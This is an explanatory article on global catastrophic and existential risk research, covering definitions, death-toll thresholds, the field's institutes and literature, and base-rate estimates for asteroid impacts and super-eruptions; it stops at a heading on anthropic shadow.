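# Global catastrophic risk as a research field: scope, methods and the main threats studied

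## What counts as a global catastrophic risk, and who studies it

Global catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation across the world. The threats usually studied include asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, natural and engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers try to estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, and they look for ways to make it less likely or limit the damage. The field has had its own name only since the 2000s. Its researchers come from philosophy, physics, climate science, economics, public health and agriculture.

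*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction (*extinction risk*) or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Global catastrophic risk* is a wider term that also includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

On the first page of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the edited book that brought that term into use, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) questioned whether dangers as different as comets and computer programs make up a single subject. They argued that the dangers share causes and effects. In many disasters much of the damage would come indirectly, through the breakdown of social order, and a large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot or aerosols and alter the climate. They also gave a practical reason to study the dangers together. Attention and money are scarce, and people who look at one danger at a time may focus on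 whichever has caught the public imagination, or take a precaution against it that makes another danger worse. The practical argument is probably stronger, since anyone with a budget has to compare these risks whether or not they have anything physical in common.

### Existential risk

"Existential risk", the older of the two terms, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to any risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes the permanent loss of potential, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet it even if its founders came to power without killing anyone.

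Later definitions changed which events count. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, compares several of them. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, counts only events that would eliminate humanity, or kill a large part of it and leave the survivors unable to rebuild society to current standards of living. This excludes a permanent tyranny that kills no one. The philosopher Toby Ord includes such a tyranny in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, because he defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes this risk from an existential catastrophe, which is the actual destruction of that potential.

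*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves's philosophical survey of possible definitions, examines what "potential" could mean. Suppose a war kills half of humanity and the survivors have an even chance of ever rebuilding. Under an *ex post* test, which depends on how things turn out, nobody could tell for centuries whether the war had been an existential catastrophe. An *ex ante* test looks at humanity's prospects just after the war, so the war could qualify even if the survivors later recovered. The result then depends on how those prospects are measured. Measured by expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, the war might have destroyed half of what humanity could look forward to. But if potential means the best future still within reach, the war might have destroyed none of it, because full recovery remains possible. Two people could therefore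 agree on every fact about the war and still disagree on whether to call it existential, and such differences may explain some of the spread in published estimates.

### Global catastrophe

Bostrom and Cirkovic gave the wider term, global catastrophic risk, a deliberately loose definition: a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". As a guide, they said that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. They left the definition vague between those points and saw no need for a precise cut-off.

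Other writers soon treated the guide as a threshold. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, described global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. This is slightly stricter than the original guide, under which someone could argue that an event with two million deaths qualifies.

The guide's lower and upper pairs of figures both equate one death with $1 million of damage. But in 2008, 10 million people were about 0.15% of humanity, while $10 trillion was roughly a sixth of a year's world output, so the damage threshold was much harder to reach. In practice, Bostrom and Cirkovic decided what counted as global by the number of deaths and gave little weight to geography. Their examples of past global catastrophes include the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both of which took place in China,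 alongside the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars.

They also drew a grid, which many later authors have reproduced. One axis is scope, or how many people a risk affects: one person, a locality, a large part of the world's population, or all the generations to come. The other is intensity, or how badly it affects them: imperceptible, endurable, or terminal, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. The personal examples are losing one hair (imperceptible), having a car stolen (endurable), and dying in a car crash (terminal). The local examples run from congestion caused by one extra vehicle, through a recession in one country, to genocide. The global examples begin with 0.001°C of warming, followed by the 1918 influenza.

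Global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells in the upper right corner of the grid, where scope is global or trans-generational and intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks occupy the corner cell, where scope is trans-generational and intensity is terminal. The grid omits a third variable, probability, because it would need a third axis.

The grid lists ageing, with a question mark, as a global and terminal risk. Sundaram and Mani call its inclusion perhaps controversial. They trace it to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body, which strongly influenced the field's early authors. They also point to the opposite worry, that longer lives might themselves raise catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid. It added a level of scope, "pan-generational", and its severity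 scale runs from imperceptible through endurable and crushing to hellish.

The grid sorts risks by kind but sets no numerical threshold. Most researchers now use one from 2016. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, defined the class as events or processes that would cause the "deaths of approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact", as quoted by the science news site ScienceAlert. Sundaram and Mani give a range of losses, from 10% to 25% of the global population. With about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, a tenth is 830 million, which is 83 times the 2008 figure.

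Some definitions don't use a death toll. One group of authors defines a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of human civilisation and makes it collapse. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that became one of the field's main funders, used the term for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse, anything from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. This definition suits a funder concerned with the far future, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows which past disasters changed the long-term trajectory, or in which direction.

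The choice of definition also affects how the two main terms relate. On the grid, existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, and most authors describe them that way. Under a strict threshold of 10% dead, some existential risks fall outside the category, such as a permanent tyranny established without bloodshed. The phrase "or have a comparable impact" allows such cases to be included, but readers must judge what counts as comparable.

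### Four past disasters and two thresholds

The difference between 10 million deaths and 10% of humanity is easiest to see in real events. The death tolls below are rough, and historians' estimates for the older events differ several-fold.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of humanity at the time | 10 million deaths | 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 20–40 million in Europe alone | Around 10%, very uncertain | Passes | Borderline |
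| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1–6% | Passes | Fails |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | 3–4% | Passes | Fails |
| COVID-19 | 7 million confirmed; 15–30 million excess deaths | 0.1–0.4% | Passes on excess deaths | Fails |

Of the four, only the Black Death might qualify for both titles, and its case is uncertain. Europe held perhaps 80 million of the world's roughly 400 million people in the 1340s. If the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, those deaths amounted to 5–10% of humanity. Deaths in the Middle East and North Africa add to that total, and there is too little evidence to estimate the toll in much of Asia. A tenth of humanity is a reasonable central estimate, but it rests on guesses about medieval populations.

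The 1918 influenza and the Second World War both qualify under the 10-million-death threshold but not under the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Most estimates put the deaths from each well above 10 million, but both fell far short of a tenth of humanity. Even on the highest estimate, the influenza would have had to kill about twice as many people to reach that share.

Whether COVID-19 meets the lower threshold for deaths depends on how they are counted. Governments confirmed about 7 million deaths, which is below the threshold, but excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in normal years, exceed it. Excess deaths are the better measure because many countries tested too few people to count their dead. The pandemic probably also meets the threshold for economic damage, since economists' estimates of the lost output ran above $10 trillion. It falls far short of the 10% standard,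 which would have required some forty times as many deaths. This may explain why researchers describe the pandemic so differently. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which implies that it was not one. Another group, whose work the paper summarises, took it as proof that global catastrophes can and will happen.

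A fixed number of deaths also has the drawback of getting easier to reach as the population grows. Ten million people were about 2.5% of humanity at the time of the Black Death and are about 0.12% now. A threshold set as a percentage of the population avoids this problem but leaves far fewer past cases to study. A dozen or more disasters have killed over 10 million people, while perhaps one or two in the last thousand years have killed over 10% of humanity. Estimating the chance of a disaster that large therefore requires extrapolating from smaller ones or finding some other method.

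Some forecasters add a time limit and count a catastrophe only if the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. The limit makes a forecasting question easier to settle, and some limit is arguably necessary, since ordinary deaths alone remove a tenth of humanity about every thirteen years. But this test measures the net fall in population, so births offset deaths. The world's population did not fall over the Second World War as a whole, for example. The world currently adds about 70 million people a year, so if births and ordinary deaths continued as normal, a 10% fall over five years would take about 1.2 billion extra deaths, rather than 830 million. In a real catastrophe births would probably drop too, which would lower the figure.

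The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. The decline of the Native American population after European contact may have amounted to a tenth of humanity on high estimates, but it took a century or more. A gradual collapse of food production under a changing climate could kill more people than any war without killing a tenth of humanity within five years. A forecaster's probability for a "10% in five years" event therefore covers only sudden catastrophes.

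### A few working concepts

Specialists in disaster risk divide a risk into components. The *hazard* is the event or process that could start a catastrophe, such as an eruption or a new pathogen. *Exposure* refers to the people and things within its reach, and *vulnerability* to the properties of a society or system that determine how much damage the hazard does. For example, the same eruption, dimming the sun for two summers, would do more damage if the world had four months of grain in store than if it had two years' worth.

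Early work in the field mostly studied hazards one at a time. According to Jehn and colleagues, critics have found this too simple and asked researchers to separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and to include how people respond, as other risk sciences do. Others have proposed classifying catastrophes by the critical systems they would break.

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per century. Four events in 2,000 years give a base rate of 0.2% a year. If the rate stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or about 18%.

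*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that both A and B happen is P(A) × P(B given A). If a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping from a laboratory and, once it escapes, a 5% chance of spreading worldwide, the chance of a worldwide outbreak by this route is 0.5%.

*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 830 million deaths has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 8.3 million people. An unlikely event can therefore outweigh a common one. Baum points out that global catastrophic risks are the risks of highest magnitude, whatever their probability, so even an improbable one may be a substantial risk.

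### The institutes

People worried about the end of the world long before studying it became a profession. Sundaram and Mani follow a history by the researchers Simon Beard and Phil Torres, who divide the field into three overlapping waves. The first consisted of concerned scientists, especially physicists whose work had led to the atomic bomb. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock shows how close its editors judge the world to be to disaster, and they wrote mainly to warn the public and governments. They tended to start with one hazard and trace a simple chain of consequences. For example, a nuclear war sets cities on fire, the fires send soot into the stratosphere, and the soot leads to famine. Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century* belongs to this tradition.

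The second wave was philosophical and began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its thinkers drew on transhumanism and on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. They cared especially about extinction because it would remove all future generations as well as the present one. Bostrom founded the first institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford in November 2005, as part of the Faculty of Philosophy and of what is now the Oxford Martin School. Ord wrote *The Precipice* while working there. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the institute of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on the institute finding people to hire.

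The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the field's basic vocabulary originated, on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, it had faced growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is only one side of the dispute, and the closure is little evidence about the quality of the institute's research.

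By then other centres existed. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, list the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Global Challenges Foundation (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). Sundaram and Mani, who work at the Cambridge centre, date its founding to 2011. Rees founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to study extinction-level threats from present and future technology. It has since added volcanoes, food systems and global justice to its programme, and was still operating in 2026.

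The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a small American think tank led by Seth Baum, one of the two most prolific authors in the field. David Denkenberger, the other, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). ALLFED has a narrower focus than the other institutes. Its researchers study how to feed people if soot or ash blocks the sun, or if electricity fails across the world. Possible foods include protein from microbes, chemically synthesised food and edible material from leaves. Jehn and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025 and found that many of its most prolific authors were affiliated with ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre or the now-dissolved institute at Oxford.

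Most of the work in the third wave of Beard and Torres's history comes from these later institutes. Their researchers focus less on single triggers and more on how a shock spreads through connected systems. They borrow methods from other fields, such as horizon scanning (systematic searches for early signs of new threats), scenario exercises and structured interviews with experts. Governments have begun to use the field's vocabulary too. The United Kingdom's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk in his 2014 report, the Finnish government sponsored a study, and the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022.

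Large parts of the world have few or no institutes that study these risks. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on them. That may be a little too strong for Asia, since Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list a Global Survivability Institute, founded in 2013, at Kyoto University. Latin America has a think tank, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

### The literature

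The amount of research on global catastrophic risk is difficult to measure because the terms are ambiguous. An "existential risk", for example, may be a risk to one company or one patient. In the most thorough attempt so far, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text.

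They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less if many documents in the set cite it, so that a famous book does not link otherwise unrelated work. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The researchers read titles and abstracts, discarded the clusters that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, and described the remaining 1,105 documents in ten clusters. About half of the original results had no meaningful link to the main group, and they searched those by hand for anything important.

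One of the ten clusters contains the field's foundational texts. The other nine cover artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, governance, emerging biotechnologies, food security after a disaster, transhumanism, risk management, and reasoning about risk. Artificial intelligence is the largest subject, with climate change close behind. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a dip in 2020. The pandemic cluster grew that year while the others shrank or did not grow, and the paper suggests that COVID-19 may have drawn researchers away from their usual subjects.

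The growth is real, but the yearly counts are inexact because they still include false positives and documents that mention these risks only in passing. Jehn and colleagues checked the trend against a separate bibliography, in which researchers had tagged relevant articles by hand, and found a similar rise. Sundaram and Mani ran a cruder search of Scopus, a commercial database, and got far smaller totals for the years up to 2024, with 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". They also found a steep increase from about 2010.

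The relative sizes of the clusters are not a reliable measure of how much each danger is studied, because the search misses researchers who study the same dangers without using the field's vocabulary. The clearest example is nuclear war, which has no cluster of its own even though scientists have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change. Most of that research neither uses these terms nor shares references with the papers that do. The lack of a cluster does not show that nuclear war is neglected, or that researchers consider artificial intelligence the greater danger. The climate change cluster likewise contains only a small fraction of climate science.

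The map is more reliable as a picture of the research community. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications, about three-quarters of authors are men, and a few people write a large part of the work on foundations and on food security. Critics inside the field have complained about this narrowness. No journal covers the whole subject, but *Futures* publishes much of the conceptual work and *AI & Society* much of the work on artificial intelligence. Sundaram and Mani note that researchers circulate much of their work outside journals, as reports, shared online documents and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, and database searches miss most of this work.

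## Asteroids and volcanoes, estimated from the record of past events

Very large eruptions and asteroid impacts are rare, but they leave traces that last for thousands or millions of years. Researchers can therefore estimate their probability from the base rate of past events of a given size, assuming that this rate will hold in the future. This is the most direct method the field has, and most of the difficulty is in counting the past events.

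### From a return period to a probability

The *return period* of an event, written τ, is the average gap between one occurrence and the next. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process, and the chance of at least one event in a time T is

P = 1 − exp(−T/τ).

The formula comes from dividing T into n short, equal slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about T/(nτ), so the chance of no event in any slice is (1 − T/(nτ))^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−T/τ), and P is 1 minus that value. An event with a return period of 500 years therefore has a chance of 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, in a given century. Compounding a yearly base rate of 0.2% gives the same answer.

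When T is much shorter than τ, P is close to T/τ. When T equals τ, P is only 63%, so more than a third of the time a full return period passes without an event. Under these assumptions, a long quiet spell doesn't make an event overdue, because the chance of one in the next century doesn't depend on when the last one happened. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, warn that return periods can badly mislead non-experts, and they prefer to give yearly probabilities.

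### The largest eruptions

Super-eruptions are the largest explosive volcanic eruptions. Rougier and colleagues measure an eruption's magnitude as the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7, so each one-point increase means ten times as much material. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least a thousand billion tonnes. The largest eruption of the last 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia, had a magnitude of about 9.1.

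Super-eruptions have an estimated return period of 17,000 years, with a 95% range from 5,200 to 48,000 years. This corresponds to a 0.6% chance per century, with a range from 0.2% to 1.9%.

The database Rougier and colleagues used lists 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years, but it is far from complete. For each size class, they plotted the running total of recorded eruptions against time. A constant eruption rate and a complete record would give a straight line, but the actual lines steepen towards the present because older eruptions are more likely to be missing. They judged by eye when the record of each class became complete and discarded everything earlier, which left mostly the last 2,000 years. For eruptions of magnitude 7.5 and above, they used the full 100,000 years and allowed for missing events.

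Rounding caused a second problem, making the recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers. In 163 cases, the magnitude came from an older index that gives a 6, for example, to every eruption from 6.0 to 6.9. The database recorded all such eruptions as 6.0, which makes large eruptions look rarer than they are. Other magnitudes seem to have been rounded to the nearest whole number. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped the eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers, so that a 6.8 recorded as a 7 stays in the right bin.

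Only four recorded eruptions fall between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of the number expected from the trend among other sizes. Rougier and colleagues suspect that roughly eight more remain undiscovered, or fewer if some recorded eruptions have been assigned to the wrong magnitude range. They fitted a smooth curve through all the sizes and used it to estimate the rate of super-eruptions. Counting only the four eruptions in their data at or above magnitude 8 would give a return period of 25,000 years. The shorter return period from the curve therefore depends partly on much smaller eruptions, and on the assumption that one trend covers all sizes.

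An earlier estimate was far lower. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, counted 42 of these eruptions in the past 36 million years and estimated a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. That implies a chance of 0.01% to 0.2% per century. Erosion and burial have probably removed many older deposits from this longer record, which would make the eruptions appear rarer than they were. The 36 million years also include two bursts of unusually intense volcanism, so the average rate may be a poor guide to the present. The newer estimate is probably better for the coming century, though the two ranges overlap slightly.

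A super-eruption would send sulphur into the stratosphere, where the resulting droplets would block sunlight, cool the surface and perhaps cause famine, but it would not necessarily be a global catastrophe. Toba is the main test case. Early researchers thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that newer evidence makes this unlikely and that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could end the species. Climate models of Toba give widely different results. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, contrasts one that showed global cooling of 8 to 17°C with another that showed less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived.

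### How often asteroids hit

The older evidence on asteroids comes from craters. Erosion and the movement of the continents have erased most of Earth's craters, so researchers count those on the Moon. They know the ages of several lunar surfaces from rocks that astronauts brought back. A crater's width indicates the size of the object that made it. To estimate the impact rate for objects above a given size, researchers divide the number of craters above the corresponding width by the area and age of the surface. They then adjust the rate for Earth's larger area and stronger gravity.

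Telescopes provide a separate check if astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes a method that also works for counting wildlife. If a telescope detects 100 large asteroids in a season and 95 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95% complete. Dividing the number of known asteroids by 0.95 then gives the approximate total.

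The method is inaccurate if some asteroids are always harder to see than others. Ordinary telescopes record reflected sunlight, so a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by combining more than 15,000 objects that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected in visible light with 428 that the space telescope WISE detected by their heat. It also calculates which orbits the Catalina survey would tend to miss. It estimates that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 m.

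Astronomers can use the orbits to calculate how often an average member of this population would hit Earth, then multiply by the number of objects of each size to get a frequency for that size. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published figures, including one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km wide and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 km wide. The chances per century are therefore about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 60,000.

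### Why the catalogue lowered the risk

In 1998 the United States Congress ordered NASA to search for all asteroids wider than 1 km, the size usually taken as the threshold for global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). The target was to find 90% by 2008, and the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) judged that NASA had nearly met it by 2009. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 found and estimates that 50 remain, which makes the catalogue about 95% complete. None of the asteroids found so far is on course to hit Earth.

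Based on the long-run frequency alone, the chance of such an impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000. That figure combines the risk from about 920 asteroids, each of which would hit Earth about once in 460 million years on average. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit and found that it will miss, its share of the century's risk drops to almost zero. About 5% of the asteroids remain unknown, so the remaining risk is about 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ord's published estimate, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, is 1 in 120,000.

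The estimate fell because a probability of this kind depends on what people know, and they now know where most of the large asteroids will be for the next hundred years. The long-run frequency of impacts has not changed, and it still applies to times too distant for anyone to calculate the orbits.

The calculation assumes that the missing asteroids are typical, but they may not be. In 2009 astronomers found one 2 to 3 km wide that orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, and such unusual asteroids may be more common among the undiscovered ones than among the known ones. The calculation also leaves out comets arriving from the outer solar system. The number of asteroids left to find is uncertain too, since NASA's count of 873 already exceeds Nesvorný and colleagues' central estimate of 830 for the total. The two figures are compatible within the margin of error, and some catalogued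 objects may be smaller than their brightness suggests.

The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. In December 2025, NASA counted 11,343 wider than 140 m and estimated that 14,000 remained to be found, so the catalogue was about 45% complete. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Nesvorný and colleagues are right about the total, the share is nearer 57%. Congress had asked for 90% by 2020. NASA now expects to reach 90% with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, after 10 to 12 years of operation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

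Researchers disagree about whether these smaller asteroids matter for global catastrophic risk. An asteroid 140 m wide would devastate a region. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, proposed that policymakers treat 100 m as the threshold for global environmental effects as a precaution, because nobody has good data on the human consequences. Other researchers, cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, argue that even a 1 km asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid 1 km wide has about a thousand times the mass of one 100 m wide, so researchers disagree far more about the consequences of impacts than about their frequency.

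### 2024 YR4

Estimated impact probabilities can change quickly, as the public saw with the asteroid 2024 YR4. A NASA-funded telescope spotted the asteroid, which is about 60 m across, in December 2024. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached about 3% on 18 February. Within a week it was below 0.01%.

It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise before falling to nearly zero. A few nights of observation determine an asteroid's orbit only roughly, so astronomers can only place it somewhere within a long, thin region of space on the date of the possible impact. Suppose this region is 1.3 million km long, every position in it is equally likely, and Earth, about 13,000 km wide, lies inside it. The chance of impact is then about 1%. More observations shrink the region to 430,000 km. If Earth is still inside,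 it takes up a larger share of the region, and the chance rises to 3%. If further observations shrink the region so that Earth lies outside it, the chance falls to nearly zero.

A rise in the estimated chance of impact is therefore no reason to expect another rise. If astronomers correctly calculate a 3% chance, about 97 in 100 such asteroids will miss, and many of those will look more dangerous for a while before being ruled out.

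### A limit from human survival

Estimates for separate hazards can't cover a natural danger that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead put an upper limit on the total risk. Let μ be the yearly probability of human extinction from all natural causes, known and unknown. If μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt), the Poisson probability of no event in that time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long was exp(−200,000μ).

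If the annual risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is exp(−200,000μ). That chance is one in a million when 200,000μ = 13.8, which makes μ 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Any higher risk would make human survival even less likely. A less demanding standard, under which survival had a one-in-ten chance, gives 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated the calculation with older starting points.

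| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk if survival was a 1-in-10 event | Yearly risk if survival was a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the weakest guide to our own species, because the genus survived while several species within it died out. Each figure is the chance of survival for an assumed risk, not the chance that the risk has that value, which would also depend on how plausible the value seemed beforehand.

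The strictest standard still allows a fairly high extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, or 0.7% per century. The one-in-ten standard lowers this to about 0.1% per century. Other evidence suggests that the true figure is lower still. The highest typical extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the median human-like species in the fossil record lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correction for gaps in the record. Only a species that has survived can calculate its own extinction risk, which might bias the result, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judge the bias to be small.

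Rougier and colleagues estimate that super-eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years. An annual rate of 1 in 17,000 is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' strictest limit of 1 in 14,000, although they write that it exceeds that limit. It is about five times their one-in-ten limit. If the estimated rate is right, humanity has lived through about twelve super-eruptions. If each had carried a 20% chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in fifteen. The survival record therefore makes it unlikely that most super-eruptions are lethal to the whole species, but it can't exclude a risk of several per cent from each.

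### Baum's objection

Baum accepts much of this argument, including that natural hazards have stayed roughly constant over human history and that our ancestors are unlikely to have survived a high extinction risk by luck. His rough formula for the yearly probability of a failure that has never happened is one divided by three times the number of years observed, which gives an extinction risk of about 2 in a million per year. But he argues that the damage also depends on how people live, which has changed completely.

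Some natural events now pose dangers that did not exist for the hunter-gatherers whose survival supports the limit. For most of human history, a moderate solar storm did no harm. Published estimates suggest that a storm like that of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, comes every 100 to 500 years, and one today could damage power networks and satellites. A modest eruption near the Strait of Malacca or Taiwan's chip factories could disrupt trade worldwide, as failures spread through connected systems. Baum suggests that a government could mistake the explosion of an object from space for a nuclear attack and retaliate. He counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when such an object prompted some kind of military reaction.

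This objection does not weaken the limit for hazards that would kill everyone however society was organised, such as a strong enough nearby stellar explosion. For extinction by a hazard that some people could survive, the limit holds only if humanity is no easier to wipe out now than it was in the past. That seems likely, since more than eight billion people live across almost every habitable region and many of them can store food and plan ahead. Baum imagines a possible exception, a future population with no subsistence farmers, which might die out after a collapse that earlier people would have survived.

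The limit still shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk for a higher estimate to be right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity. To be consistent with the survival record, that person must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit, in which case most of the danger would come from human activity.

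The limit on the risk of civilisational collapse is much weaker, because civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. The same one-in-ten calculation over that period gives an upper limit of 1 in 4,300 per year, or 2.3% per century, which is twenty times the limit on extinction. For the industrial world economy, which has existed for perhaps 200 years, the upper limit is more than 1% per year. Human survival is even weaker evidence about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, because the species could have lived through many of them.

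To estimate the risk of collapse from asteroids and volcanoes, researchers have to multiply the frequency of each hazard by the chance that it would cause a collapse. A super-eruption is several hundred times more likely this century than the impact of an undiscovered asteroid wider than 1 km. Astronomers can lower the estimated asteroid risk by finding asteroids and calculating their orbits, but geologists can't do the same by cataloguing volcanoes, because they can't calculate the date of an eruption. The chance of collapse is much harder to estimate than the frequency, and Baum notes that nobody has yet studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause one.

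## How our own survival biases the record

We can study the record of past catastrophes only because our ancestors survived them. If an eruption had wiped out those ancestors a million years ago, nobody would be here to study the record. The bias that arises because only survivors can observe the record is called an *observation selection effect*. Bostrom's *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000) developed a general theory of reasoning from such evidence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the idea to natural hazards and argued that past frequencies lead researchers to underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could kill all observers. The "shadow" is the set of past events that no observer could find. Critics accept that such events are unobservable but deny that this biases the estimate.

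### The toy model

The argument rests on a simple model, which Ćirković had published three years earlier. In a given period, a catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, it prevents later observers with probability Q. (The original papers use Q for the chance of survival, so their formulas look different.)

Ćirković and colleagues consider an even chance (P = 0.5) of an eruption like Toba's per million years of human evolution, with a 90% chance that it wipes out humanity (Q = 0.9). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have such an eruption, which would leave 450 planets without observers and 50 with survivors. Observers would therefore exist on 550 planets, including the 500 without an eruption, and only 50 of the 550 would have an eruption in their past. The observers would infer a probability of 50/550, or about 9%, when the true figure is 50%.

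In general, a share 1 − PQ of the planets still have observers, and a share P(1 − Q) have both observers and a catastrophe in the record. The frequency in the record is therefore

P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ),

which is too low by a factor of (1 − PQ)/(1 − Q). In the example this factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5.

The size of the bias depends mostly on how lethal the catastrophe is. If Q is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the factor falls to 1.06, which is too small to notice in a geological estimate. If Q is 0.99, the factor rises to about 50, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 1. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

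### Which hazards it could affect

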